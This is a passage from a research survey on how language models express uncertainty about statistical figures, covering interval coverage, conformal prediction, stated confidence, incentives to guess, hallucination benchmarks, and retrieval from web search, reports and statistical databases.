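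More reasoning also helped on these questions. Claude Opus 4.5's ranges contained the true value 65% of the time at low effort and 73% at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained two or three points, but GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. Hobor and colleagues' finding that reasoning brings no consistent gain may therefore apply only to statistics that models cannot work out by thinking longer. In most models, coverage also fell for larger numbers, from over 80% for true values between 1 and 10 to under 65% for those above 100,000, where most population counts lie.

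The objection also assumes that all of the Zagreb questions concerned obscure figures. Hobor and colleagues describe them as derived statistics that do not appear word for word in published sources. But a quarter of them come from NCD-RisC, which offers its estimates for download by country, sex and year, the same categories the questions use. A separate coverage figure for those 100 questions would better show how often the models' ranges contain published health statistics than the overall coverage of 9% to 44%.

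None of these tests includes the newest models. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but on a different task. The models received an invented dataset and a story about it, wrote code to estimate the effect of one variable on another, and gave a 95% range for the effect. Of the 2,231 ranges, 39% contained the true effect. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 46%.

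In 72% of the misses, the estimate was acceptable but the range was too narrow. It typically needed to be 2.7 times as wide to include the true effect. The ranges included the true effect 79% of the time when the data were clean and 29% of the time when key variables were available only as very noisy measurements. In most of the failures, the models had computed their ranges with standard statistical formulas or by resampling the data. These methods capture sampling error but can miss other errors, such as a poor reconstruction of the noisy variables. Because the models computed these ranges by analyzing data, the coverage rates cannot be applied to recalled figures, but they do show that overconfident ranges persist in much more capable models.

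### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction corrects a model's ranges from the outside. It needs no access to the model's weights and no theory of why the ranges are too narrow, only a set of similar questions with known answers. Hobor and colleagues applied it in these steps:

1. Ask the model for an estimate and a 95% range on n calibration questions, whose true values the researcher has.
2. For each one, divide the distance between the truth and the estimate by the width of the range. An estimate of 10% with a range of 9% to 11% and a true value of 16% gives 6/2, or 3.
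3. Sort these scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. This is the correction factor q.
4. For a new question, replace the model's range with the estimate plus or minus q times the width of the original range.

Suppose that q is 3 and the model answers a new question with 20% and a range of 18% to 22%. The range is 4 points wide, so the corrected range is 20 ± 12, or 8% to 32%. This is six times as wide as the original, because the formula puts three full widths on each side of the estimate. Hobor and colleagues report factors of mostly 2 to 5 and say the ranges grow by the same multiple. But under their formula, a range centered on the estimate grows by twice the factor, or mostly 4 to 10 times.

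After the correction, coverage was close to 95% for most combinations of model, effort and dataset, but the ranges were wider and much less informative. A health planner can use a range of 18% to 22%, but a range of 8% to 32% may not even show whether a condition is rare or common. The wider range does, however, more accurately reflect how far the model's answer could be from the truth.

Epstein and colleagues used a version that extends both ends of every range by a fixed amount, which suits answers on a common scale such as powers of ten. Coverage rose to nearly the requested level for all the models. The wider ranges also improved the interval score, for which lower is better. For GPT-4o mini, it fell from 238 to 109 at the 99% level and from 28 to 21 at the 90% level.

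The method has a mathematical guarantee, but it needs enough calibration questions. Using 30% of a 100-question dataset provides 30. Position 0.95 × 31 then rounds up to 30, so the factor is the largest score, and one outlier can determine the width of every range. With fewer than 19 questions, the required position is beyond the end of the list, and no finite factor can guarantee 95%. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 questions, but the largest of 15 scores guarantees only 15/16, or about 94%.

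The guarantee also rests on an assumption called exchangeability. The new questions must resemble the calibration questions as if someone had shuffled them all together and picked the calibration set at random. Hobor and colleagues met this condition by splitting each dataset at random. It fails in many of the situations that matter for social statistics:

- A factor from questions about Britain and the United States will be too small for Nigeria, where models recall official figures much less accurately.
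- A factor from inflation rates before the training cutoff will be too small for later ones.
- A factor from labour statistics need not suit health statistics, which is why Hobor and colleagues computed a separate one for each dataset.
- A factor for one version of a model may be wrong after the provider replaces it.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average across all questions. If ranges contain the truth for 98.75% of easy questions and 80% of hard ones, and 80% of the questions are easy, overall coverage is still 95%. But ranges for the hard questions miss the truth 20% of the time, four times the overall rate, so a user who asks mostly hard questions gets less reliable ranges than the 95% figure suggests.

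The correction also does not remove bias from the model's estimates. The formula extends a range equally in both directions from the estimate. If a model estimates a condition's rate at 18% when the true rate is 40%, the range must extend 22 points upward to include the truth, so it also extends 22 points downward, to below zero. Shifting the estimates first by the average error on the calibration questions would allow narrower ranges with the same coverage, if estimates for the new questions have the same bias.

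## Doubt expressed in words, refusals and guesses

Most people who ask a chatbot for a figure do not ask for a 95% range, so they have to judge from the wording of the reply how far to trust it. The reply can signal doubt through hedging words, a stated percentage of confidence, a refusal to answer, or the precision of the number. Suppose someone asks what share of households in a remote rural district have piped water, and the census figure is 31.0% (the district, figure and replies are invented).

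| Signal | Reply | How it compares with 31.0% |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging words | "Probably about a third" | Close, but "probably" could mean a 55% chance or a 90% chance |
| Stated confidence | "37%, and I am 60% sure" | Misses by 6 points, but four in ten such answers should miss |
| Abstention | "I don't know" | Cannot be wrong, but gives the reader nothing, even if the model could have ruled out 80% |
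| Precision | "37.4%" | Misses by 6.4 points, although the decimal suggests an error of less than 0.1 |

Hedging words are the hardest to test because they have no agreed numerical meaning. A model can also use them simply because it was told to. One prompt in *ConflictScore* (2026), a paper on how models handle conflicting documents, tells the model to use phrases like "some sources suggest" where the evidence is uncertain or varies. "Probably" in a reply may therefore reflect an instruction about style rather than doubt about the statistic.

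Researchers can test a model's stated percentage of confidence only over many questions, and only if they define what counts as a correct answer. Being 60% sure of the exact figure is a much stronger claim than being 60% sure of coming within 10% of it. Whether abstaining is the best reply depends on what the model could have said instead. No US unemployment rate exists for October 2025, so abstaining is the only correct reply to a question about it. For the water question, a rough estimate might be more useful to the reader.

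### False precision

A number has false precision if it has more digits than the knowledge behind it supports. If a model's errors on districts like this one follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the true value lies within 5 points of the estimate 38% of the time and within half a point 4% of the time. It lies within 0.05 points, the precision implied by writing "37.4%", about 0.4% of the time.

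A decimal in a model's answer is sometimes justified. Agencies usually publish percentages to one decimal place, so a model that recalls the published figure will include the decimal. But a model that has learned this format can also give an invented figure to one decimal place, and the reader can't tell the two apart. Comparing a model's errors on answers with and without decimals would show whether the answers with decimals are more accurate.

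The closest measurement concerns the precision of stated confidence. In the life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues, 98.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's confidence values were rounded, compared with 18.0% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The study also gives each model's expected calibration error. This measure sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

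ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m and n is the total. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error of 2.5 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4 one of 6.3. Most of the other models fit the same pattern, with less rounding going along with better calibration, so the extra digits were not just decoration. But life tables let a model work out a probability by reasoning, which it can't do for a district's water supply.

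### Tests of stated confidence

The life-expectancy questions were one of six sets in the study, which tested models from 2024 and 2025 on about 6,300 questions after cleaning. Across all the sets, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles and when judging whether a supplied answer was true, and underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them.

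Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence grows as the life-expectancy questions get harder. A coefficient of 0 means a model lowers its confidence in step with the difficulty, and 1 means it does not lower it at all. The average was 0.17 for reasoning models and 0.73 for the others. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996, so it barely lowered its confidence as the questions got harder. If other models behave the same way, overconfidence will be worst on the statistics they recall least well, such as Nigerian survey figures.

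Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller study on newer models, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. They put 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, kept 99 of them, and compared three ways of estimating whether an answer is right. The scores below give the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher value than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

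| Signal | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated along with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Confidence requested afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three further answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well. This is different from calibration, because a model that always gave 60% confidence to right answers and 50% to wrong ones would score a perfect 1.0 for separation and still be badly underconfident. DeepSeek Flash was somewhat underconfident when asked afterwards, giving an average confidence of 77.6% although 90.9% of its answers were right.

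Agreement between repeated answers did worse because the models often repeated their mistakes. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine errors in all three further answers, and Claude repeated two of its eight. The scores are rough because there were so few errors, but the result fits Zou and Liu's finding that averaging 20 answers from one model hardly improved its estimates.

The wording of the question also affected how much confidence the models reported. The team kept each answer fixed and asked for confidence again in two ways, once on a scale from 0 to 100 and once as the probability of being wrong. Confidence in 4% to 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold, depending on the model and the wording. Software that shows users a figure only when confidence is above 80% would therefore show or hide some figures solely because of how the question was worded.

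The study also shows that errors in the reference answers can distort the results. Automatic scoring put the two models' accuracy at 86% and 88%, but checking every apparent error by hand raised it to 90.9% and 91.9%. One reference answer gave the tennis player Jimmy Connors ten Grand Slam titles, but the model had correctly answered eight. Meyer and colleagues point out that a correct answer marked wrong looks exactly like overconfidence. Likewise, a model that gives the FBI's violent crime rate with 95% confidence will look overconfident if the reference value comes from the victim survey.

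### Whether stated confidence is only more text

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, argue that a model generates these percentages in the same way as any other text. In their view, it has learned how people express confidence, but not how often people are right when they do. They conclude that calibration has to come from outside the model, for example through conformal prediction, and that larger models will not remove the problem. All three are affiliated with a company that builds the alternative they recommend, a model trained directly on quantitative records.

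The percentage a model states is generated text, but it may still be informative. The model's answers are generated text too, and they are often right. The percentage is informative if it depends on something related to correctness. The probe that Gekhman and colleagues trained suggests that it could, since a model's hidden states contain information about whether a proposed answer is true.

The experiments give the argument mixed support. Claude Haiku 3 largely fits it, because its confidence hardly changed with difficulty, but DeepSeek-R1, with a coefficient of 0.05 on the same questions, does not. Rewording shifted the stated confidence, which suggests that style influences it, but style alone could not have separated right answers from wrong ones as well as stated confidence did in the trivia test. The case for outside correction is stronger than the case for ignoring stated confidence,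 because nobody can tell from a single "90%" which kind of model produced it.

### Why models guess

A model that can express doubt may still guess, and the way researchers score answers gives it a reason to. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs k points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − k × (1 − p)

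Answering beats declining when this is above zero, which happens when p is greater than k/(1 + k).

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Error costs 1 point | Error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −0.90 | −2.80 |
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Answering pays above | 0% | 50% | 75% |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, any guess with some chance of success beats "I don't know". Guessing is more attractive with numbers because a tolerance turns some near misses into correct answers. For the district with 31.0%, the model with a standard deviation of 10 points has almost no chance of guessing the exact figure, but it succeeds about a quarter of the time if the scorer accepts anything within 10% of the reference value. *NaijaFacts* rewards guessing because it marks refusals wrong, while *WorldBench* does not because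 it leaves refusals out of the score.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, built a general explanation on this incentive. The first part of their argument is that a model will make errors even if its training text contains none. Generating only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones, and some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern that would help. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of them wrong after its initial training.

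The second part explains why later training does not remove these errors. Developers compare models on benchmarks that mostly mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A model that always guesses will rank above an equally knowledgeable one that expresses doubt. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose changing the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding separate tests for hallucination. Each question would include a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points, as in the last column of the table.

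The birthday argument applies only partly to official statistics. A district's water figure may appear in a single PDF, but unlike a birthday, it tends to resemble the figures for neighbouring districts. A model that never learned the figure can still guess close to it, so the argument applies more to exact figures than to rough estimates.

In a reply, *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (2025), Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield accepted much of the analysis but doubted the remedy. Xing argued that users expect an answer to almost everything and would leave a chatbot that declined perhaps 30% of their questions. Estimating uncertainty also takes extra computing, which is easier to justify in medicine or finance than in a consumer product. If Xing is right, new benchmark rules would not be enough, because developers would still have a commercial reason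 to let models guess.

A threshold works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is 88% confident but right 79% of the time will answer when the threshold is 80%, although it should decline. Training with a penalty might make the model more careful, but stating a penalty in the question does not make it better at judging whether its answer is right.

### How often current models guess

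The most current figures come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Its benchmark AA-Omniscience tests recall of facts, not just statistics. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the original version in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including business, health, law and software engineering. The version in use since October 2026 has 3,000 questions.

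Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

incorrect answers / (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate therefore measures how often the model, when it did not answer correctly, gave a wrong answer instead of a partial one or none. The first two rows below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the rest from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

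| Model | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | max | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | max | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% |

A rate of 50% does not mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The firm also publishes a net score, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Combining the scores gives approximate results per 100 questions:

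| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Score if an error costs 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17.3 | 17 | 48 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 4.6 | 37 | 54 | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2.1 | 50 | 46 | 42 |

Leaving partial answers aside, about 21% of Claude Opus 5.5's answers were wrong, compared with 7% of Carbon's and 4% of Argon's. Claude leads if there is no penalty for errors, and Carbon leads if each error deducts one point or three. Argon would lead if the penalty were more than about four points. The best model therefore depends on how much harm a wrong figure does compared with a missing one.

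The rate is an imperfect measure of guessing because it counts a wrong answer the model had good grounds for the same as a blind guess. A low rate also doesn't indicate knowledge, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on an earlier version of the test, at 1%.

Rates from different versions of the test are not comparable either. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put that model's rate at 15% in September, before the October revision, and it was 4% afterwards. GPT-6 Astra's rate went from 51% to 50%. The revision removed questions that had become too easy, which does not obviously explain why one model's rate fell so much while the other's hardly changed.

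These results suggest that the incentive to guess does not determine how a model behaves. All these companies compete on much the same benchmarks, but their models' rates range from 4% to 59%. A developer can also reduce guessing without losing accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% to 51% between OpenAI's previous model and GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. The rate then rose again with GPT-6.2 Astra, which is nine points above GPT-6 Astra on the revised test. Argon's caution may have lowered its accuracy, which in September was 5 points below that of Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

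The firm's main ranking also penalizes wrong answers, much as Kalai and colleagues proposed. Accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the overall index and avoiding hallucination for 5%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. For a model with Carbon's results, one more guess therefore raises the index only if its chance of being right is above about 58%. For Claude Opus 5.5, the break-even point is about 83%. It has fewer wrong answers and unanswered questions in total, so each new error changes its hallucination rate more.

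Telling a model to decline to answer when it lacks good information helps only partly. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models unreliable documents and told them to answer "I don't know" if they had no trustworthy source. Every model had an error rate above 35%, and most repeated the unreliable information nearly every time. The models are more than a year old, and the test covers how they use supplied documents, not what they recall.

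### Two published figures for one fact

Confidence and abstention both rest on the assumption that a question has one right answer. When two agencies publish different figures, a model can give one of them correctly and confidently but still mislead the reader by leaving out the other.

In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recall both versions of a disputed fact. Their benchmark, *ElephantBench*, has 1,094 questions based on about 400 disagreements between web pages. They used language models to find contradictions among pages that developers' quality filters would normally discard, and kept a question only if independent sources supported both answers. Human reviewers then checked the questions. The 32 models could not use search and were prompted to state every value they recalled if reputable sources disagreed.

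| Model | Both accounts | Only one | Neither, or an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |

The strongest models nearly always recalled one account, so an ordinary test with a single reference value would not have shown when they left out the other. People rarely ask a chatbot to report disagreements, so chatbots probably give both accounts even less often in normal use. Combining all 32 models' answers helped, but for 206 questions no model gave both accounts.

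The share of complete answers, averaged over all the models, varied with the kind of disagreement: 38.9% for differences in measurement or estimation, 30.5% for differences in scope or definition, and about 18% each for changes over time and direct conflicts between reports. The number of deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic was one of the easiest cases, and 30 of the 32 models gave both 50 million and upwards of 100 million, perhaps because writers often mention the two estimates together. No model gave both reported counts, 78 and 80, of the votes in favour of New Zealand's marriage bill at its first reading. Questions on government and civic affairs had a complete answer only 12.0% of the time.

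Pan and colleagues also counted how many documents in a public training collection supported each account. For each standard deviation increase in documents supporting the more common account, the share of answers that gave only one account was about 14 percentage points higher. For each standard deviation increase in documents supporting the rarer account, the share of complete answers was about 15 points higher. These are correlations, and the collection only approximates each model's training data.

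The same imbalance probably affects official statistics. If news reports print the FBI's violent crime rate more often than the victim survey's, a model may give the FBI's 3.6 per 1,000 for 2024 and leave out the survey's 23.3. Likewise, it may give the first estimate of job growth and leave out the revision. The results for definitions and measurement suggest that models do better when sources differ in method than when one figure has replaced another, but *ElephantBench* did not test agencies' figures separately.

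However, giving both figures is not always the best answer. The vote count of 78 was later corrected, so presenting it as an equal alternative to 80 would mislead the reader. A superseded job estimate needs a date and a note that the agency has revised it. For crime rates, both figures are valid but measure different things, so the reader needs the definitions. *ElephantBench* can give full credit for the two values alone, so an answer with full marks may not explain why they differ.

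A single confidence percentage cannot distinguish doubt about a figure from doubt about which figure the user wants. Suppose a model assigns a 95% probability to having recalled the FBI's figure correctly, but only 60% to the user wanting police records. The probability that it gives the figure the user wants is then 0.95 × 0.60, or 57%. "I am 57% sure" would wrongly suggest that the model recalled the number poorly. Naming the source is more useful to the reader, as in "3.6 per 1,000 in police records, and far more in the victim survey".

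## Looking figures up in documents and statistical databases

A language model can look up a figure in three main ways. It can search the web and read the pages it finds, answer questions about a document the user supplies, or write a query for a statistical database, which returns the stored figure. In published tests, web search often gave wrong figures, supplied documents gave mixed results, and database queries were highly accurate on questions that the database covered. But a database can return a correct figure for a different question from the one the user meant.

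### One question looked up in three ways

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes local health estimates in a dataset called PLACES. Mendoza, Aronson and colleagues used PLACES to test several models in *Improving LLM Access to Federal Open Data*, a US government pilot study published in May 2026. One question was what percentage of people in Wayne County, Michigan, experienced food insecurity in 2022. PLACES has two answers, a crude rate of 19.4% and an age-adjusted rate of 20.3%. The age-adjusted rate is what the county's rate would be if its mix of ages matched that of a standard population.

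To answer, a model needs the right source, definition, period and table cell. If the user wants a comparison or a conclusion, the model also has to draw an inference from the figure. The table lists what can go wrong at each step.

| Step | Web search | Supplied document | Database query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | A third-party page may rank above the CDC's | The user may have supplied an old edition | The database may not be the right one for the question |
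| Definition | The page may not say whether the rate is crude or age-adjusted | The model may take the wrong one of two similar columns | The query may name the wrong measure |
| Period | The page may give an earlier year's figure | The year on the cover may not be the year of the data | The query may give the year of release instead of the year of the data |
| Table cell | The table may not load, or the model may misread it | The model may read the wrong row | The database returns the cell that matches the query |
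| Inference | The model may treat a chance difference as real | Same risk | Same risk |

Several of these errors occurred in the pilot. The 2024 release of PLACES contains data for 2022, but models that needed a 2022 figure typically looked in the 2022 release. This mistake caused most of the wrong answers about PLACES in the first round of testing.

Another question was whether Brooks County or Cameron County had the higher rate of diabetes. Cameron's estimate is slightly higher, but the reference answer is that the margins of error are too wide to show a meaningful difference. A model could retrieve both figures correctly and still answer incorrectly by naming Cameron.

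### The IMF test of ChatGPT

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes growth figures and forecasts for most countries in its *World Economic Outlook*. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, an IMF paper, tested whether chatbots could reproduce them. According to the economics blog Conversable Economist, the prompt asked for a table of growth rates for the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest issue. ChatGPT's results were:

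| How the team asked | Number of prompts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatedly in one conversation | 10 | 34% |
| In separate conversations | 10 | 17% |
| Repeatedly in one conversation, with the report supplied | 5 | 14% |

The blog gives neither the ChatGPT version nor the scoring rule. The team probably scored individual figures, because marking each of the ten tables simply right or wrong could only have produced multiples of 10%. Each table has 56 figures, so 14% would be about 39 correct figures out of 280.

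Many of the wrong figures may have been close. The IMF revises its growth rates from one issue to the next, so a figure from the previous issue can differ by a tenth of a point. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025) describes a plausible error on government debt. The chatbot gave 117.1, while the October 2024 *World Economic Outlook* had 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt. The chatbot's figure is 5% below the gross figure, so a test with a 10% tolerance would count it as correct.

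The result for the supplied report is surprising, since ChatGPT had been given the correct figures, but it is also the weakest part of the test. All five prompts were in one conversation, where ChatGPT had access to its earlier replies, so it could have repeated a single misreading in all five tables. The difference between 34% and 17% has the same problem, because the ten answers from one conversation may largely repeat one table that happened to be better than average.

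In the US government pilot, GPT-4.1 answered almost every question correctly when the prompt included the database's response. That response was a short record with a label for each value, whereas the *World Economic Outlook* is a long report with many similar tables. The two results suggest that models can reliably read a figure that has been isolated for them, but have trouble finding it in a long document. Tebrake and colleagues recommend that users of ordinary chatbots begin with broad prompts, then settle on a dataset, and only then ask for the figures.

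### Web search for the British economy of 1973

A British trial shows in more detail how web search goes wrong. Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025), by Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness, asked a range of chatbots and search tools for the percentage change in UK GDP in each quarter of 1973. They chose an old period because few websites would have the figures. The tests took place on 4 and 5 June 2025, and the reference values come from the Office for National Statistics (ONS). These are some of the results:

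| Source of the answer | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ONS | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Gemini | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Copilot, first attempt | 5.3% | 0.5% | −0.7% | −0.1% |
| Copilot, second attempt | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| ChatGPT, first attempt | 5.0% | 0.1% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Perplexity | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Summary above Google's search results | 9.6% | 6.5% | 3.4% or 5.8% | 3.7% or 13.2% |
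| Llama 3.1, without search | 0.5% | −0.4% | −0.7% | 0.6% |

ChatGPT had copied its figures correctly from the page it cited, an old ONS release whose data stop in 2018. The ONS has since revised the first two quarters by 0.1 points each but left the old page online, at an address almost identical to that of the current page. When Nellis and Furness repeated the question on another day, ChatGPT declined to answer and instead explained how to calculate the changes.

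In Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial*, Nellis attributes the errors mainly to searches that selected old pages. This explains ChatGPT's answer and, according to the report, may also explain Copilot's first attempt. It is less likely to explain Perplexity's error, because its first-quarter figure was 3.2 points too low, far more than the revision between the two ONS pages.

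Google's summary probably answered a different question. Combining the four quarterly changes gives the growth over the whole year:

1.049 × 1.002 × 0.991 × 0.996 ≈ 1.037

GDP in the last quarter of 1973 was therefore 3.7% higher than in the last quarter of 1972, which matches one of the two figures the summary gave for that quarter. That figure, at least, seems to be growth since the same quarter of the previous year. It may well be correct, but the user had asked for the change from one quarter to the next.

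Google and Claude both found the correct ONS page but failed to give the right figure. The page was the top search result below Google's wrong summary. It was also the first source Claude cited, but Claude looked at the page's annual data instead of its quarterly data and gave no answer.

The trial used only one question and a few attempts per tool, so it cannot measure how accurate web search is in general. The tools have also changed. Gemini and Google's search summary disagreed in June but gave consistent answers by September. Recall was no better than search. Without search, Llama 3.1 gave different figures on each of four attempts, and none was close to 4.9% for the first quarter.

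Search works well for some figures. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, models with web search moved their estimates of US indicators to the official value once it was published. Many news reports carry those figures on the day of release. For obscure figures, search brought little or no improvement in *LocalBench* and in small tests by Hobor and colleagues and by Plečko and colleagues. Search seems to help only if some page states the exact figure prominently.

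### Searching a fixed collection of reports

An organisation can avoid unreliable web pages by letting the model search only documents the organisation has chosen. *AfriEconQA* (Ajayi, 2026) tested this with 236 World Bank reports on African economies. The software divided the reports into 64,892 overlapping passages of about 1,000 characters. For each question, it ranked the passages by relevance and gave the top three to a language model, which wrote the answer.

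Ajayi compared two ways of ranking passages. Keyword search matches the words of the question. Embedding search converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds passages whose numbers are close to those of the question. The table shows results for a sample of 300 of the benchmark's 8,937 questions. A second model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for factual agreement with the reference answer.

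| Model and search method | Right passage among the three | Average score | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini, no search | – | 0.08 | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o, keywords | 43.7% | 0.29 | 13.7% |
| GPT-4o, Google embeddings | 84.0% | 0.50 | 21.3% |
| GPT-4o, both methods combined | 78.3% | 0.51 | 22.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, both methods combined | 78.3% | 0.51 | 27.0% |

The best search method returned the right passage among its three results for 84% of questions, but GPT-4o's average score was only 0.50. Much of the loss therefore occurred after the software had found the passage. Cutting reports into short pieces may contribute, because it can separate a number from the table heading that gives its year or unit. Also, only about a third of the questions ask for a single fact. Others ask for lists, comparisons or explanations, where a correct answer can easily differ from the reference wording.

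Keyword search did poorly because economic reports repeat terms such as "GDP" and "fiscal year" throughout. This is a serious problem for statistics because the passages giving last year's and this year's figures may differ in only a few characters.

The comparison with recall is inexact because the model without search was GPT-5 Mini, while the models with search were GPT-4o and Qwen. The difference in scores therefore reflects both the search and the choice of model. Ajayi also takes GPT-5 Mini's low score as evidence that these figures are almost absent from training data, but the score alone does not establish this, because a model can encode a figure and still fail to recall it.

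Some questions require a calculation as well as a lookup. *DRAMA* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding which US national park had the highest visitor spending in 2023. The figures are in a table on pages 27 to 39 of a 68-page PDF. The table lists 433 sites, of which only 63 are national parks. No column identifies the parks, so the analyst has to notice that their names end in "NP", then choose the right one of seven columns of numbers and find the largest value among the parks.

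The team's system, DramaBot, does this work in stages. It searches for a reliable source, copies the data into a table, and has a model write a short program that computes the answer. It keeps a record of the source, the table and the calculation, so a reader can check each stage. An error in the filter can still go unnoticed. If the list labelled a site such as Denali "national park and preserve", the filter for names ending in "NP" would leave it out. The omission might not change which park comes first, but it would change an average for all the parks.

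DramaBot was correct on 86.5% of 200 tasks, 6.9 times the accuracy of OpenAI's research agent. Half of the tasks asked whether a claim was true, for example, that births in Ireland fell by 10.3% between 2022 and 2023 (they fell by 5%). Half of these claims were false, and DramaBot answered "false" when it found no data, so it could get credit without evidence. The comparison with OpenAI's agent also needs caution, because the agent's implied accuracy is about 12.5%, while guessing on the claims alone would give 25% over all the tasks. This suggests that the agent often failed to complete the task, rather than just finding wrong figures.

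*Trusting your LLM* (Dotter and Shao, 2026) also found that models made large errors when they analysed complex statistical data by reasoning only in text, and were much more accurate when they could run code.

### DataGemma: checking figures or fetching them first

In 2024, in an experimental project called DataGemma, Google tried two ways of connecting a model to Data Commons, its collection of public statistics from bodies such as the United Nations, the CDC and census bureaus. The DataGemma models are now out of date, but *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) measured several of the steps separately, which shows where such systems fail.

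One version checks each number as the model writes it:

1. The model writes a figure from memory, along with a short question about that figure in plain English.
2. Software identifies the indicator, place and date in the question and turns them into a database query.
3. Data Commons returns its own figure, which appears beside the model's.

The team wrote 101 questions by hand and evaluated this version on its answers to them. The table covers only the figures for which Data Commons returned a value. Its first two rows are differences between published percentages. About 7% of cases fall into none of the four groups.

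| Which figure was right | Smaller model (7 billion parameters) | Larger model (27 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the Data Commons figure | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Only the model's figure | 2.7% | 7.0% |
| Both | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Neither | 32.5% | 27.2% |

When the two figures differed, the one from Data Commons was much more likely to be right. But overall it was right only about 58% of the time, even though it came from a collection of official statistics. The errors arose mainly because the software returned a related statistic instead, often because Data Commons lacked the one the question needed. The database returned a figure for only about 23% to 24% of the models' questions.

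The other version fetches tables before the model answers. A small model turns the user's request into simpler questions, Data Commons returns tables for them, and a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, writes the answer from the tables. The results depended on which small model wrote the questions.

| Result | 9 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered with figures from the tables | 24% | 29% |
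| Quoted figures that were accurate | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Inferences that were correct | 71.9% | 76.4% |
| Inferences that were wrong | 6.1% | 19.5% |
| Inferences that the data did not support | 22.0% | 4.1% |

Without the tables, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave only 28 figures in response to the same 101 requests, and 39% of those figures were accurate. The 99% accuracy with tables is much higher, but it measures how faithfully the model copied, because evaluators compared each quoted figure with the table that the software had fetched. An exact copy from a table for the wrong indicator would still count as accurate.

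Inferences were much less reliable than figures. Some were wrong, such as a list of the top five countries with one missing. Others went beyond the data, such as inferring from a median age of 35 that a place has many young professionals and families. Together, these two kinds made up about a quarter of the inferences. A reader could therefore check every number in an answer, find no errors, and still accept a false conclusion.

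Most requests got no figures from the tables, usually because Data Commons lacked the data or because the small model wrote incomplete or incorrect questions. In about a tenth of these cases, the software fetched usable tables but Gemini did not use them.

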